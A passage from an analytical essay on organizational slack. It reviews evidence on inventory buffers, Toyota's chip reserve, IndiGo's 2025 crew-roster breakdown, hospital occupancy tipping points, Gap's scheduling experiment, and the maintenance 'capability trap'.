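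Leibenstein would have expected the first of those results, because a firm with a lot of slack probably has more waste. The result also means that a successful cut at such a firm is a poor guide for a firm with little slack. The advantage of cutting in good times is harder to interpret, since a firm that is already doing well may simply continue to do so.

Gittell, Cameron and colleagues (2006), in *Relationships, Layoffs, and Organizational Resilience*, compared how the major US airlines recovered in the four years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The attacks hit all these airlines on the same day, and none had brought the shock on itself. Most laid people off almost immediately to save money, and the researchers concluded that the layoffs held back recovery. Airlines that laid off staff also tended to have entered the crisis with weak financial reserves and an unviable business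 model.

Southwest and Alaska airlines refused to cut any jobs, while Continental announced layoffs but paid severance, according to the University of Michigan's *Companies in crisis* (2004). US Airways and American went back on earlier commitments about severance and benefits, and their employees sued them. Southwest and Alaska regained their earlier traffic, revenue and share performance more quickly. Kim Cameron, one of the researchers, argued that employees who had kept their jobs worked together on new responses to the crisis.

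With so few airlines, it is difficult to separate the effect of keeping staff from that of Southwest's other characteristics, especially since it had reserves partly because its business was successful. The evidence for holding cash is somewhat stronger, because an airline that could not meet its payroll could not choose to keep its staff. Cameron objected that companies that gave up their reserves in the 1980s and 1990s, much as Jensen had advised, had little left to meet their commitments in a crisis.

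### When supplies stop

Supply disruptions offer a better test because a firm's inventory was in place before the trouble began. One way to measure their effect is an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's movement. Hendricks and Singhal did this for 519 announced supply chain disruptions and found that shareholders lost about 10 percent on average over two days.

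Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang (2009), in *The effect of operational slack, diversification, and vertical relatedness*, studied 307 supply chain disruptions announced between 1987 and 1998. Share prices fell less at firms with more slack in their supply chains. Having several lines of business made no significant difference, and firms spread across more countries did worse.

Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may differ from what happens. Investors also react badly to slack that looks like a mistake. Hendricks and Singhal (2009), in *Demand-Supply Mismatches and Stock Market Reaction*, examined 276 announcements of excess inventory made from 1990 to 2002 and found that share prices fell after those too.

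Baghersad and Zobel, in *Organizational Resilience to Disruption Risks*, looked at operating results instead. They searched more than 11,000 news articles for disruptions at US companies from 2005 to 2013 and ended up with about 140 at manufacturers. They compared each firm's return on assets with that of similar firms over the two years after the disruption. People with supply chain jobs, recruited online, read a description of each event and rated its severity.

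In severe disruptions, firms with more inventory than their industry's average had smaller initial and total losses. In mild ones, they seem to have lost slightly more. Extra inventory thus resembles insurance, which costs money even when it isn't needed. Some of these estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The results for other measures of slack differed from those for inventory. Spare plant and equipment had no significant effect. Firms that waited a long time between paying suppliers and collecting from customers lost more in severe events. This measure includes stock, but the analysis already counted stock separately, so it probably reflects money tied up in unpaid invoices, which can't keep a production line running as spare parts can.

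The largest of these tests, *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2022), used monthly customs and tax records from about 33,000 French exporters. It compared firms that had been importing parts and materials from China with firms that imported them from other places. China's lockdown in early 2020 closed factories there a month or two before Covid disrupted production elsewhere.

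In a working paper, Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and Mejean (2021) found that domestic sales at the exposed firms fell 5.5 percent relative to the others from February to June, and exports fell 5 percent. The gap was widest in April, at 15 percent for exports, and had closed by June. To check that the effect came from the lockdown, they repeated the analysis on data from a year earlier and on firms that import from the United States, and found no similar drop in either case.

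Exposed firms that held large inventories before the crisis had no statistically significant fall in exports relative to unexposed firms. The inventory figures came from earlier balance sheets, so the lockdown cannot have affected them. Firms with large inventories may have differed in other ways, but this is probably the best evidence that inventory protects a firm from a short stoppage.

Having suppliers in several countries before the lockdown helped much less, because firms without them found new suppliers once it began. In a later summary, *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms* (2024), the same researchers add that diversification did help where the Chinese input was standard and had substitutes.

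Short stoppages are the easiest to cover. Martin and colleagues note that after eighteen months of the pandemic, stocks in French manufacturing had fallen to a historic low and the buffers were no longer enough.

### The price of running lean

In *Spread Too Thin* (2023), Julio Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, measured what firms gain by holding less stock and what protection they lose. He searched news reports and company filings to identify about 185 US manufacturers that had adopted just-in-time production, which replaces large stocks with small, frequent deliveries. He compared them with the rest of a sample of about 2,500 manufacturers between 1971 and 2019.

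After firms adopted just-in-time, their inventory fell 13 percent relative to sales, while sales rose 9 percent and sales per worker rose 7.5 percent. Adopters also grew more steadily. But when bad weather struck a supplier's home area, adopters' sales dropped 8.6 percent more than those of other firms. That figure comes from comparing customers of the same supplier in the same year, which left only 172 firms. A looser comparison across 349 firms found a gap of 2.5 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Ortiz knew only the location of each supplier's headquarters, and he thinks this makes the estimates too low because the factories may be elsewhere.

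On these numbers, running lean looks better, because a firm that sells 9 percent more in every ordinary year and 8.6 percent less in an occasional bad one still sells more overall. But Ortiz does not claim that just-in-time caused the whole gain, since the firms that adopt it may be those best placed to benefit.

Lean inventories also affect the wider economy. Ortiz modeled an economy with many lean producers and compared it with one fitted to data from the 1970s and 1980s. The lean economy's profits were 8.8 percent higher in normal times, but a supply shock on the scale of early 2020 reduced its output more than twice as much. An earlier version, Ortiz (2022), compared the lean economy with one that had no just-in-time firms, and found a 1.3 percent gain in firm value and a contraction roughly 15 percent deeper. Both versions show the same trade-off, but its size depends heavily on the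 model's setup.

### Toyota's chip reserve

Toyota, the company most closely associated with just-in-time production, decided it needed an exception after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The disaster put its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials at risk, and production outside Japan took six months to return to normal. Toyota then listed 500 priority items, including semiconductors, which take too long to make for a factory to wait for new ones after a disaster.

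*How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, a March 2021 Reuters article by Norihiko Shirouzu, described how the reserve worked. Toyota required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long the chips took to arrive after an order. Chip manufacturers, traders and parts makers such as Denso held the stock. Toyota paid for the arrangement by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers every year.

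The reserve was only part of Toyota's plan. Fortune (2021) describes a database called Rescue that maps Toyota's suppliers and their own suppliers. A Toyota executive said it had cut the time to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Toyota also bought some parts from several suppliers, and it had made its own chips for three decades. These measures make it hard to say how much of what followed was due to the reserve.

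When chips ran short worldwide, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and Honda all slowed or suspended some production. Toyota instead raised its output and its profit forecast. In February 2021 its finance chief said that the company had secured "one to four months of stocks as necessary" for various components, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Days later another earthquake disrupted other suppliers, and Toyota had to pause 14 production lines for two to four days despite its stock of chips.

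AFP's *Lessons from 2011 disaster help Toyota ride out chip shortage* (2021) reported that the shortage had barely affected production by May. That protection lasted only until August, when, with chips scarce and Covid outbreaks closing parts factories in South-East Asia, Toyota announced that it would cut its planned worldwide output for September by about 40 percent. Even so, Fortune (2022) reported that Toyota outsold General Motors in the United States in 2021.

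A reserve of a few months can last longer than its name suggests, because deliveries in a shortage seldom stop altogether. If suppliers still deliver a share d of what the factory needs, then

months covered = months of stock ÷ (1 − d)

Four months of chips would last ten months if deliveries ran at 60 percent of need. Harman, an audio company that supplies Toyota, first ran short of some chips in November 2020, ten months before the September cuts. Actual delivery rates varied from chip to chip, so this calculation is only illustrative. The reserve still gave Toyota time to look for other supplies while its competitors were already closing lines.

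### How much slack is right?

These studies do not yield a general target, such as 30 days of inventory or three months of wages, partly because many of them measure each firm's slack against its industry's average. That comparison can show whether the leanest firms in an industry do worse than the rest, but not whether the whole industry is too lean, because then the average is too low as well. Whole industries could plausibly be too lean, since US businesses' inventories have fallen by about 20 percent relative to sales since 1970, according to Ortiz.

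The shock studies allow a rough estimate of what a buffer might save. Suppose a French manufacturer with annual sales of 100 million euros relies on Chinese parts, and a lockdown reduces its sales by 5 percent for five months. It loses about 2.1 million euros in sales, or 0.6 million in profit if it keeps 30 cents of each euro after variable costs. An extra month's supply of everything it buys might be worth 4 million euros and cost 0.4 million a year to hold. Even if that stock prevented the entire loss, it would pay for itself only if such a lockdown happened about once every eighteen months or more often.

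The 5 percent is an average, and it is probably an underestimate because the firms in the comparison group also suffered indirectly. But doubling it would lengthen the interval to only about three years.

Now suppose the whole loss comes from one missing part, and a month's supply of it is worth 100,000 euros. Holding the extra month's supply costs 10,000 euros a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented the loss from a single lockdown in sixty years. The case for a reserve therefore depends much more on which item it contains than on how much slack the firm has overall. To find that item before a crisis, the manufacturer would need to know who supplies its suppliers, as Toyota did once it built Rescue.

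## What happens when staff and equipment are scheduled with almost no margin?

Spare working time can't be stored like spare parts, so airlines, hospitals and shops have to build most of their buffers into the schedule, as reserve crews, empty beds or an extra person on the shop floor. When managers remove those buffers, employees often make up the difference by working longer, working faster or keeping their own time free. This can hide the loss until employees reach a limit, as happened at the Indian airline IndiGo in December 2025, where the limit was a legal one.

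### IndiGo's cancellations

In early 2024, India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced stricter rules to reduce pilot fatigue. The rules tightened limits on duty hours and night flying and required longer, more predictable rest (The Wire, 2026). In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, civil aviation minister Naidu (2025) told parliament that the rules took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. IndiGo had promised full compliance and said it was ready for its winter schedule.

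Longer rest means each pilot can fly less, so the same timetable may need more pilots. The number depends on the margin already in the roster. Suppose an airline rosters its pilots for 95 of every 100 hours they may legally work, and new rest rules cut the limit to 92. It now lacks crews for about 3 percent of its flying. If it had rostered them for 85 hours, it would still have 7 hours to spare.

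IndiGo seems to have been much closer to the first case. The DGCA's inquiry found that an "overriding focus" on maximizing the use of crew, aircraft and network had "significantly reduced roster buffer margins", according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). Joy's *DGCA slaps Rs 22.20 crore fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* quotes further findings that planners had tried to maximize duty periods and had left "minimal recovery margins". They relied increasingly on extended duty, last-minute changes of aircraft ("tail swaps") and "dead-heading", which means flying crew as passengers to where their next flight starts. These practices can get more flying out of the same people and planes, but they also make flights depend on each other, because a pilot who flies to another city to start a shift can't start on time if the first plane is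 late.

From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo could not assign enough crew to its flights. It cancelled 2,507 and delayed another 1,852, and more than 300,000 passengers were stuck at airports. On 5 December it operated only 706 flights. By the time Naidu addressed parliament, the daily total had recovered to more than 1,800.

Much of the damage probably came from the way one missing crew disrupts later flights, since longer rest alone would hardly ground three flights in five. Suppose a crew is scheduled for four flights and twelve and a half hours of duty, and the legal limit is thirteen. If the first flight leaves an hour late and the crew never makes up the time, the fourth would end half an hour over the limit, so the crew has to stop after three. Unless a reserve crew is waiting at that airport, the airline cancels the fourth flight. The aircraft and crew then spend the night in the wrong city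 and are missing for the next morning's flight, so an hour's delay has disrupted two flights. With ninety minutes of spare duty time instead of thirty, the crew could have completed all four flights within the limit.

Southwest Airlines went through a similar cascade in December 2022, although it began with a winter storm. Other US airlines recovered within days, while Southwest canceled nearly 17,000 flights. Its crews and aircraft were scattered across the country, and its scheduling software could not match them to flights as fast as the situation changed, so employees tried to do it by telephone. The US Department of Transportation later fined the airline $140 million. Southwest had kept all its staff after September 2001, but in 2022 having enough staff helped little because it could not get them to the right airports.

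IndiGo may also have had enough pilots in total. An internal document seen by Hindustan Times listed 4,575 pilots in November 2025 for a fleet of 307 Airbus aircraft. A common benchmark of six two-pilot crews per aircraft gives 3,684, so by that measure IndiGo had 891 to spare. But an airline needs more crews per plane if it flies each plane for more hours a day or if rest rules become stricter, so some of the surplus may not have been real. Spare pilots are also of little use on the day if they are in another city or on compulsory rest.

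### What the regulator found and ordered

The DGCA blamed over-optimization of operations, poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software support, and weaknesses in management structure and operational control. Over-optimization means continuing to improve a proxy after the real goal has stopped improving with it. Here the proxy was how fully the airline used its crews and aircraft, and the real goal was a timetable it could fly.

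Most of the detailed findings concern managers, who did not identify gaps in their planning or keep enough reserve. The finding about software is much vaguer. The regulator cited "deficiencies in system software support", while The Wire's summary uses the slightly stronger "deficiencies in software systems at the airline". The inquiry's full report is confidential, according to Business Standard's *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*. It is therefore unclear whether software built the tight rosters or only failed to repair them, and there is no basis for calling this a failure caused by AI. A rostering program told to maximize duty hours could produce such rosters, but so could human planners given the same instruction.

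InterGlobe Aviation, which operates IndiGo, summarized the regulator's eight orders of January 2026 for investors in its *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). The fines totalled 222 million rupees, or about 2.5 million US dollars. Most of that was a daily penalty of 3 million rupees for 68 days of non-compliance with the new rules, ending on 10 February. The rest was six one-time fines of 3 million rupees each, including one for inadequate buffer margins in the roster. The regulator thus penalized the missing reserve as an offence in itself, though the amount was trivial for a large airline. By the time Naidu spoke, IndiGo had refunded more than 7.5 billion rupees to passengers, over thirty times the total fines.

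IndiGo also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it gets back in stages as the DGCA verifies reforms. Staffing, rostering and fatigue management account for 150 million of this, and better digital systems for the same amount. The rest depends on changes in leadership and board oversight. The DGCA cautioned the chief executive and warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess the combined effect of the winter schedule and the new rules. It told the airline to remove the head of its operations control centre from that job, and it warned three other managers. The government had already directed IndiGo to add reserve crew.

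IndiGo told a competition inquiry that the disruption was a "one-off event" with partly unforeseen causes and that the DGCA agreed, according to the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). But the rules had been public for more than a year, and the DGCA's findings describe how IndiGo routinely built its rosters. The airline offered the commission a crisis management group and better treatment of passengers whenever it cancels more than 30 percent of a day's planned capacity for reasons within its control. Those measures would help after a disruption has begun, but reserve crews might prevent one.

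Naidu told parliament that other Indian airlines kept operating smoothly, so the rules alone do not explain the disruption. He had an interest in blaming the airline, since opposition members were asking whether the government bore any responsibility, and his ministry also ordered an inquiry within the DGCA. It is also hard to separate thin rosters from poor preparation, because either generous reserves or good preparation alone might have spared an airline most of the disruption.

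### Hospital wards

A full hospital can't turn away a stroke patient, so it relies on buffers, which Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) describe in *Stress on the Ward*. The most obvious is empty beds, since hospitals typically plan for average occupancy of 85 to 90 percent. Managers can also ask for overtime, hire temporary staff or postpone planned operations. Doctors and nurses work harder and give the sickest patients priority. When these buffers run out, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress leads them to make more mistakes. Kuntz and colleagues therefore expected deaths to stay level as a ward filled and then to rise sharply beyond some point.

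They tested this on the discharge records of 82,280 patients from 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia, bleeding in the digestive tract, or a hip fracture that needed a replacement. The researchers followed patients for up to seven days, starting at the first midnight after admission. For each day, they identified the highest midnight occupancy the patient had experienced so far.

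Averaging occupancy over each patient's stay would have linked very high occupancy to more deaths even if crowding were harmless. An average over two days is more likely to be extreme than an average over seven, and many short stays are short because the patient died.

Their model of how occupancy affects the risk of death on a given day has two parts:

effect of occupancy = b × occupancy + c × (occupancy above the tipping point)

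The second part is zero until occupancy reaches the tipping point. The researchers estimated b, c and the tipping point from the data. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, time of year, day of the week and lasting differences between departments.

The estimated tipping point was 92.5 percent occupancy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 88.9 to 96.0. Below it, occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths. Of the 14,321 patients who experienced occupancy above that level, 541 died. Under the model, 463 would have died if occupancy had never passed the tipping point, so crowding raised deaths in this group by about 17 percent. The 78 extra deaths were one in seven deaths among the exposed patients and one in 55 deaths in the whole sample.

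Departments were above the tipping point on 4 percent of days, yet 17 percent of patients experienced at least one such day. A hospital could easily miss the problem in its overall figures, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Researchers identify the safety ‘tipping point’ at which hospitals fail* (2014).

Kuntz and colleagues used a second model to account for the possibility that doctors on a crowded ward send healthier patients home early, which would leave sicker patients behind and make crowding look deadlier than it is. The model allowed the decision to discharge a patient to depend on aspects of health that the records don't show. In that model, the tipping point was 92.4 percent. They also compared smooth curves and lines with up to nine bends, and a line with a single bend fit best. This differs from the queueing formula, in which waits lengthen at every step toward full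 use. Patients may well wait longer on a ward that is 85 percent full, but staff seem to protect them from the worst consequences for as long as they can.

The same model provides a rough estimate of what extra slack would cost. Giving every department 1 percent more fully staffed capacity would save about 22 lives a year, at a cost of 1.37 million euros per life. If the departments kept the extra beds ready but staffed them only on days above the tipping point, the cost per life would drop to 0.79 million euros. Hospitals could also pool their beds with others nearby. This would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths without adding a bed, although the estimate ignores the cost of moving patients. No hospital tested any of these options in the study. Staffing beds only on the busiest days also assumes that extra doctors and nurses can come in at short notice, and keeping them available is itself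 a form of slack.

### Does 92.5 percent apply anywhere else?

The 92.5 percent figure probably doesn't apply elsewhere, even at another hospital. Kuntz and colleagues had no reliable count of the beds in use in each department, so they defined a department's capacity as the most patients it had at midnight on any day of the study period. Suppose a department has 40 beds and had 36 patients on its busiest night. Just over 33 patients would be 92.5 percent of that peak but 83 percent of its beds. A manager who applied the figure to the bed count would allow 37 patients, one more than on the department's busiest night.

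The study also had no data on daily staffing, so it can't show whether a full ward with plenty of nurses is as dangerous as one with too few. Its data are more than twenty years old, and Kuntz and colleagues noted in 2013 that working conditions in German hospitals had deteriorated since the data were collected, while the use of nursing pools had improved. These changes could move the tipping point in either direction.

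Hospitals also differ in what overwhelms them. *When volume pushes hospitals over the edge*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a study in which one hospital reached its limit when its emergency department had more than five psychiatric admissions at once, while another handled that number without trouble. Early signs of strain often came from staff who work across departments, such as housekeepers and engineers, and a bed count doesn't include those signs.

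Other organizations could still copy the approach. An airline, for example, could compare its daily cancellations with the hours of legal duty time left in that day's roster and look for a point where cancellations begin to climb. It would need enough bad days to estimate that point, which was the main difficulty even with the records of 83 hospitals. The estimate might be easier with missed connections between crews, which are less serious than cancellations but much more common. Kuntz and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals study falls and medication errors, which are more frequent than avoidable deaths.

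### Fitting shop staff to the forecast

Shops routinely schedule staff with little margin, though the consequences are rarely fatal or newsworthy. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a shop's rostering program works. The finance department starts with sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year, and an algorithm adjusts them for business trends and the weather. The software then converts this forecast into hours of labour and assigns them first to full-timers, then to part-timers according to their stated availability.

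Staffing forecasts can be very detailed. Gap, the American clothing chain that Williams and colleagues studied, records sales and customer traffic every 15 minutes. Suppose a program calculates that a shop needs two people at 12:00, four at 12:15 and two again at 1:00. Nobody will take a 45-minute shift, so the program covers the peak with overlapping shifts of four or five hours. If the peak moves the next week, the shifts move too. Over four weeks at Gap, one part-time worker's shifts began anywhere between 5 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., and their weekly hours ranged from 13 to 22.25.

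Matching staff closely to expected demand can still leave too few people at busy times. Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan (2015), in *Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores*, used hourly records of traffic, sales and labour from 41 stores of a large chain. They used a model based on queueing theory to calculate how many staff each store should have had, then compared that with how many it did have. All 41 stores were systematically understaffed during a three-hour peak. Random forecasting errors would have left some stores with too many people at the peak and others with too few, so the cause seems to be how the chain planned its labour.

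An earlier version of the paper estimated that matching staff to traffic would reduce lost sales by 6.15 percent and improve profitability by 5.74 percent. Those figures come from a model that assumes store managers try to maximize profit, but a manager with a fixed budget of hours may not be free to do so. The right staffing level also differs between stores, and *Setting Retail Staffing Levels* proposes estimating it for each one from past revenue and from planned and actual staffing.

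Gap's headquarters gave each store a weekly budget of staff hours that left managers little room. One manager said headquarters sent the whole district an email that highlighted in red any store that had gone over budget. Managers could edit the computer's schedule, and many did, because it didn't account for what each employee was good at.

Better forecasts of customer traffic would not have made the schedules stable either, because changes in traffic explained only 30 percent of the week-to-week variation in paid hours. Managers attributed much of the rest to headquarters, which changed promotions, deliveries and executive visits after managers had posted the schedule. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and got 11.

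### The Gap experiment

Williams and colleagues persuaded Gap to test steadier schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They randomly assigned 25 of the stores to treatment or control. The other three had taken part in a pilot and stayed in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 controls. In the treatment stores, the researchers introduced five new practices, only one of which clearly added slack.

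| Practice | What changed in the treatment stores | Did it add slack? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted extra staffing | One or two more people for a four-hour period each day, at 13 of the 19 stores | Yes |
| Guaranteed hours | 77 part-timers got a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week | Not for the store as a whole, since average hours per worker did not rise |
| Core schedules | Managers tried to give people the same days and times each week | No, only predictability |
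| Standard shifts | Shifts started and ended at more regular times | No, only predictability |
| Shift-swapping app | Employees could trade shifts, and managers could post extra ones | No, mainly more control for employees |

Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, found that the package raised sales by 3.3 percent and cut labour by 1.8 percent, so sales per hour of labour rose by 5.1 percent. The analysis compared stores by assigned group, regardless of how well their managers followed the practices, which is a cautious way to measure the effect. The 2018 report gave a 7 percent rise in median sales, but the 3.3 percent figure is the better one to use because it comes from the peer-reviewed analysis.

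Extra staffing was a very small part of this experiment, so the results don't prove that extra staff pay for themselves. It cost about 31,200 dollars, or 2,400 for each of the 13 stores that received it. At an assumed wage of 12 dollars an hour, one additional person for four hours a day costs 336 dollars a week, so the money would last about seven weeks of the 35-week trial. Total labour in the treatment stores went down. The experiment also tested the five practices together, so the results can't separate the effect of the additional staff from that of the steadier schedules. Managers at stores with extra staffing thought it had reduced theft, but there is no other evidence on that point.

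Predictability probably explains more of the gain, even though schedules improved only modestly. In weeks with the new practices, 41 percent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time, compared with 46 percent in other weeks. Kesavan and colleagues attribute the better results to employees putting in more effort and facing fewer obstacles to working their scheduled hours. For example, managers said that people arrived on time more often once they could catch the same bus every day. Experienced employees were also less likely to leave, though overall turnover did not change.

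Managers in the treatment stores often overrode the scheduling software to make this work, and some found it saved them time. One said the weekly schedule now took an hour and a half to write instead of three or four hours. The software matched hours to forecast sales but didn't account for regular start times or the time managers spent on scheduling.

Just before the trial, Gap made two other changes at all its US stores. It required managers to post schedules two weeks ahead, and it ended on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they began. On-call workers keep the afternoon free but usually earn nothing if the store is quiet, so the store has a buffer that costs it almost nothing, at the employees' expense. Without these shifts, managers had to find another way to cover a sudden rush, and those in the treatment stores could use the app to offer extra shifts to whoever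 wanted them. The control stores had also lost their on-call shifts, so the experiment doesn't show what ending them cost Gap or what it was worth to employees.

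## What else is lost besides protection against shocks?

Spare time and staff are also useful between emergencies. People can try new ideas, service a machine before it breaks and learn each other's jobs. A daily operating report seldom shows when any of this stops. If the shop drops its fourth worker, the wage bill falls the same week, but no figure shows that the others no longer have time to look for a better supplier.

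### Exploring and exploiting

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished two uses of an organization's time and money. *Exploitation* is getting better at what the organization already does, through refinement, efficiency and execution. *Exploration* is looking for something better to do, through search, experiment and play. An organization that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never becomes good at any of them. Exploitation alone can leave it stuck with an inferior method. Because both draw on the same resources, every organization has to choose between them. March pointed out that organizations often make this choice implicitly, for instance through their procedures for building up or reducing slack.

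Exploration tends to lose this competition because its returns are less certain, take longer to arrive and often benefit a different part of the organization. For example, suppose a shelf of familiar tea earns the shop 100 euros a week. A new brand has a one-in-five chance of earning 150 euros and otherwise earns 60. A four-week trial loses the shop 88 euros in earnings on average. A success brings in an extra 50 euros a week for the remaining 48 weeks of the year, or 2,400 euros. With a one-in-five chance of success, that is worth 480 euros on average, so the trial is a good investment over a year. But a manager whose results are due at the end of the month would do better to keep the old tea.

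The advantage of exploiting a familiar method also grows over time. As people get better at it, any new method looks worse in comparison, even one that would eventually work better.

March illustrated another danger with a simulation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 facts. Their organization has an official "code" of rules and received wisdom. In each round, people may adopt the code's beliefs, and the code may be updated to match the beliefs of people who are right more often than it is. The organization gained the most knowledge when the code was updated quickly but people adopted its beliefs slowly. If everyone conforms at once, nobody has a better idea left to add to the code. The model includes no budgets or spare hours, so it bears on slack only indirectly. Still, a retail chain that uses software to impose the best shelf layout found so far on every branch overnight could lose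 the unusual layouts that might have led to a better one.

### Does slack produce new ideas?

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, reported that innovation rises with slack up to a point and then falls, the same upside-down U that other researchers have found for performance. Slack encourages people to experiment, but it also weakens discipline over which projects continue. Their data covered 264 functional departments but only two multinational corporations, and departments that innovate a lot may get more slack as a reward. The head of another department also can't tell from the curve whether that department has too much slack or too little.

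In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018) used university breaks, when students have whole days free, to study spare time that doesn't depend on past success. They measured innovation by the number of projects posted on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund new products and creative work. The data covered 165,410 American projects from April 2009 to April 2015. The researchers counted a city as on break in any week when one of the top 200 US colleges within five miles of its centre had a break. They then compared each city with itself in other weeks, adjusting for nationwide changes in the same week.

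A college break added 0.024 projects per city per week. Cities with a college on break averaged 0.396 projects in those weeks, so they would have had about 0.372 without the break. By that comparison, spare time raised the number of projects by about 6 percent. Agrawal and colleagues describe the increase as up to 45 percent because they compare it with the average across all cities and weeks, which was 0.052. That average is low because most of the cities have no top college nearby and post very few projects.

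The effect seems to come from the free time. Breaks at top engineering schools were associated with more technology projects but not more art projects. Breaks at art and design schools were associated with more art projects, though this link was weaker. Unexpected snow closures also increased the number of projects. The number of projects didn't dip just before or after a break, as it probably would have if students had only changed when they posted them.

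The extra projects were unusually bad or good. When Agrawal and colleagues sorted projects into 15 groups by the money they raised, breaks added projects to the lowest group and the top seven, and removed some from the second-lowest. They argue that free time makes people less selective about which ideas to pursue, but also lets them put more work into each one. Projects posted during breaks had longer descriptions and more updates. Complex projects posted then were also more likely to have a team, perhaps because its members were all free at once.

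Free time may help people finish ideas more than come up with them. In an earlier version of the study, Agrawal and colleagues emphasized the mundane work of launching a project, such as administration, planning and promotion. The snow days fit that explanation, since a student is more likely to finish a campaign page in a day than to invent a product.

This evidence comes from students on a crowdfunding site, where the money raised is only a rough measure of an idea's value. An employee with a free afternoon has different skills and incentives, and may go home early rather than work on a new idea.

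### Is unplanned free time a good way to pay for innovation?

A manager might reply that an organization that wants new ideas should set up a research budget and fund the best proposals, because that would cost less than keeping everybody slightly underemployed and hoping for an invention. *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) reports a similar complaint from critics, who say slack weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research.

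The reply is right about scattered free time. Suppose four employees each work 40 hours a week and are idle for 10 percent of it, a few minutes at a time. Together they have 16 idle hours, but none of them can build anything in such short gaps. For the same wages, the firm could give one of them two clear days. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people need continuous blocks of time for their most promising ideas, and that complex ideas need people with different skills to have those blocks at the same time. They note that Google moved from letting employees spend 20 percent of their time on their own projects toward its Area 120 program, which gives teams up to several months.

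Screening also seems to help. In May 2012, Kickstarter began requiring hardware projects in its design and technology categories to provide a working prototype, a manufacturing plan and details of the creators' experience. Afterwards, the share of projects with funding goals above 30,000 dollars rose during breaks in those categories relative to the others, which suggests that the rules reduced the number of weak projects that free time had encouraged. LinkedIn's internal incubator required employees to build a prototype and pass two rounds of judging. Projects then had to show progress after 30 and 60 days to continue.

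But the two clear days are still slack, because the firm doesn't need them for its present output. A manager who pursues only utilization would remove them as readily as the idle minutes, and perhaps sooner, since they are easier to find on a roster. A research budget can't fully replace them, because a committee can fund only what somebody can already describe, and an employee may need a day or two of tinkering to get that far. The best approach is probably to give employees a small amount of protected time without requiring a proposal, then screen their ideas strictly before granting more. Innovation is therefore a good reason to plan some slack, but not to keep whatever slack already exists.

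### Maintenance and the capability trap

Maintenance and improvement are easier to justify than exploration, since everyone agrees that machines need servicing. Organizations neglect them anyway, and Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how this can happen even under capable managers. Their account starts from a simple relation:

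output = hours spent working × capability

Capability here is how much each hour of work produces. It builds up slowly when people spend time on maintenance, training and better methods, and it decays slowly when they don't. Managers who need more output can add hours or raise capability. Overtime increases output immediately, but only while it lasts. An hour spent on improvement doesn't help meet today's target, but it may raise the output of every later hour.

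The trap comes from the delay. Suppose a workshop has 40 hours of labour a week, spends 8 of them on maintenance and makes 10 units in each of the other 32. In the first quarter, the manager moves 6 hours from maintenance to production. By the second quarter, worn machines have cut capability to 8 units an hour.

| | Production hours | Maintenance hours | Units per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
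| Maintenance kept, both quarters | 32 | 8 | 10 | 320 |
| Maintenance cut, first quarter | 38 | 2 | 10 | 380 |
| Maintenance cut, second quarter | 38 | 2 | 8 | 304 |

In the first quarter, output rises by 19 percent and the cut looks like a success. In the second quarter, output is 5 percent below its original level and 76 units below the 380 that the manager now expects. Moving the last 2 hours of maintenance into production brings output back to 320, the same as before the cut, but the workshop now does no maintenance and its machines are still wearing out.

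Output over the two quarters averages 342 units a week, compared with 320 if the workshop had left maintenance alone. A manager judged on half-year results would come out ahead, and so would a program that learned from half a year of data. In this example, the cut becomes a loss only later, as capability keeps falling.

Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager pressures staff to put in six more productive hours each per week. They find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and spending less time on the web, and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the extra output, and concludes that each person had been wasting six hours a week instead of two. When capability drops months later, the manager is likely to think that the staff are slacking off again.

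In 1991, an internal comparison at the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best firms in the industry, yet its plants were running 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy fixing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. Du Pont also held too many spare parts but still paid extra for rush deliveries of parts it needed. It had plenty of slack by some measures, but it lacked the time for planned maintenance that would have made much of that slack unnecessary.

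Neglected maintenance also makes other buffers more necessary. A manager at an electronics plant told the researchers that supervisors with no time for preventive maintenance wanted "lots of protective inventory" because everything was so unpredictable. Queueing theory also predicts a greater need for buffers, since breakdowns make service more irregular.

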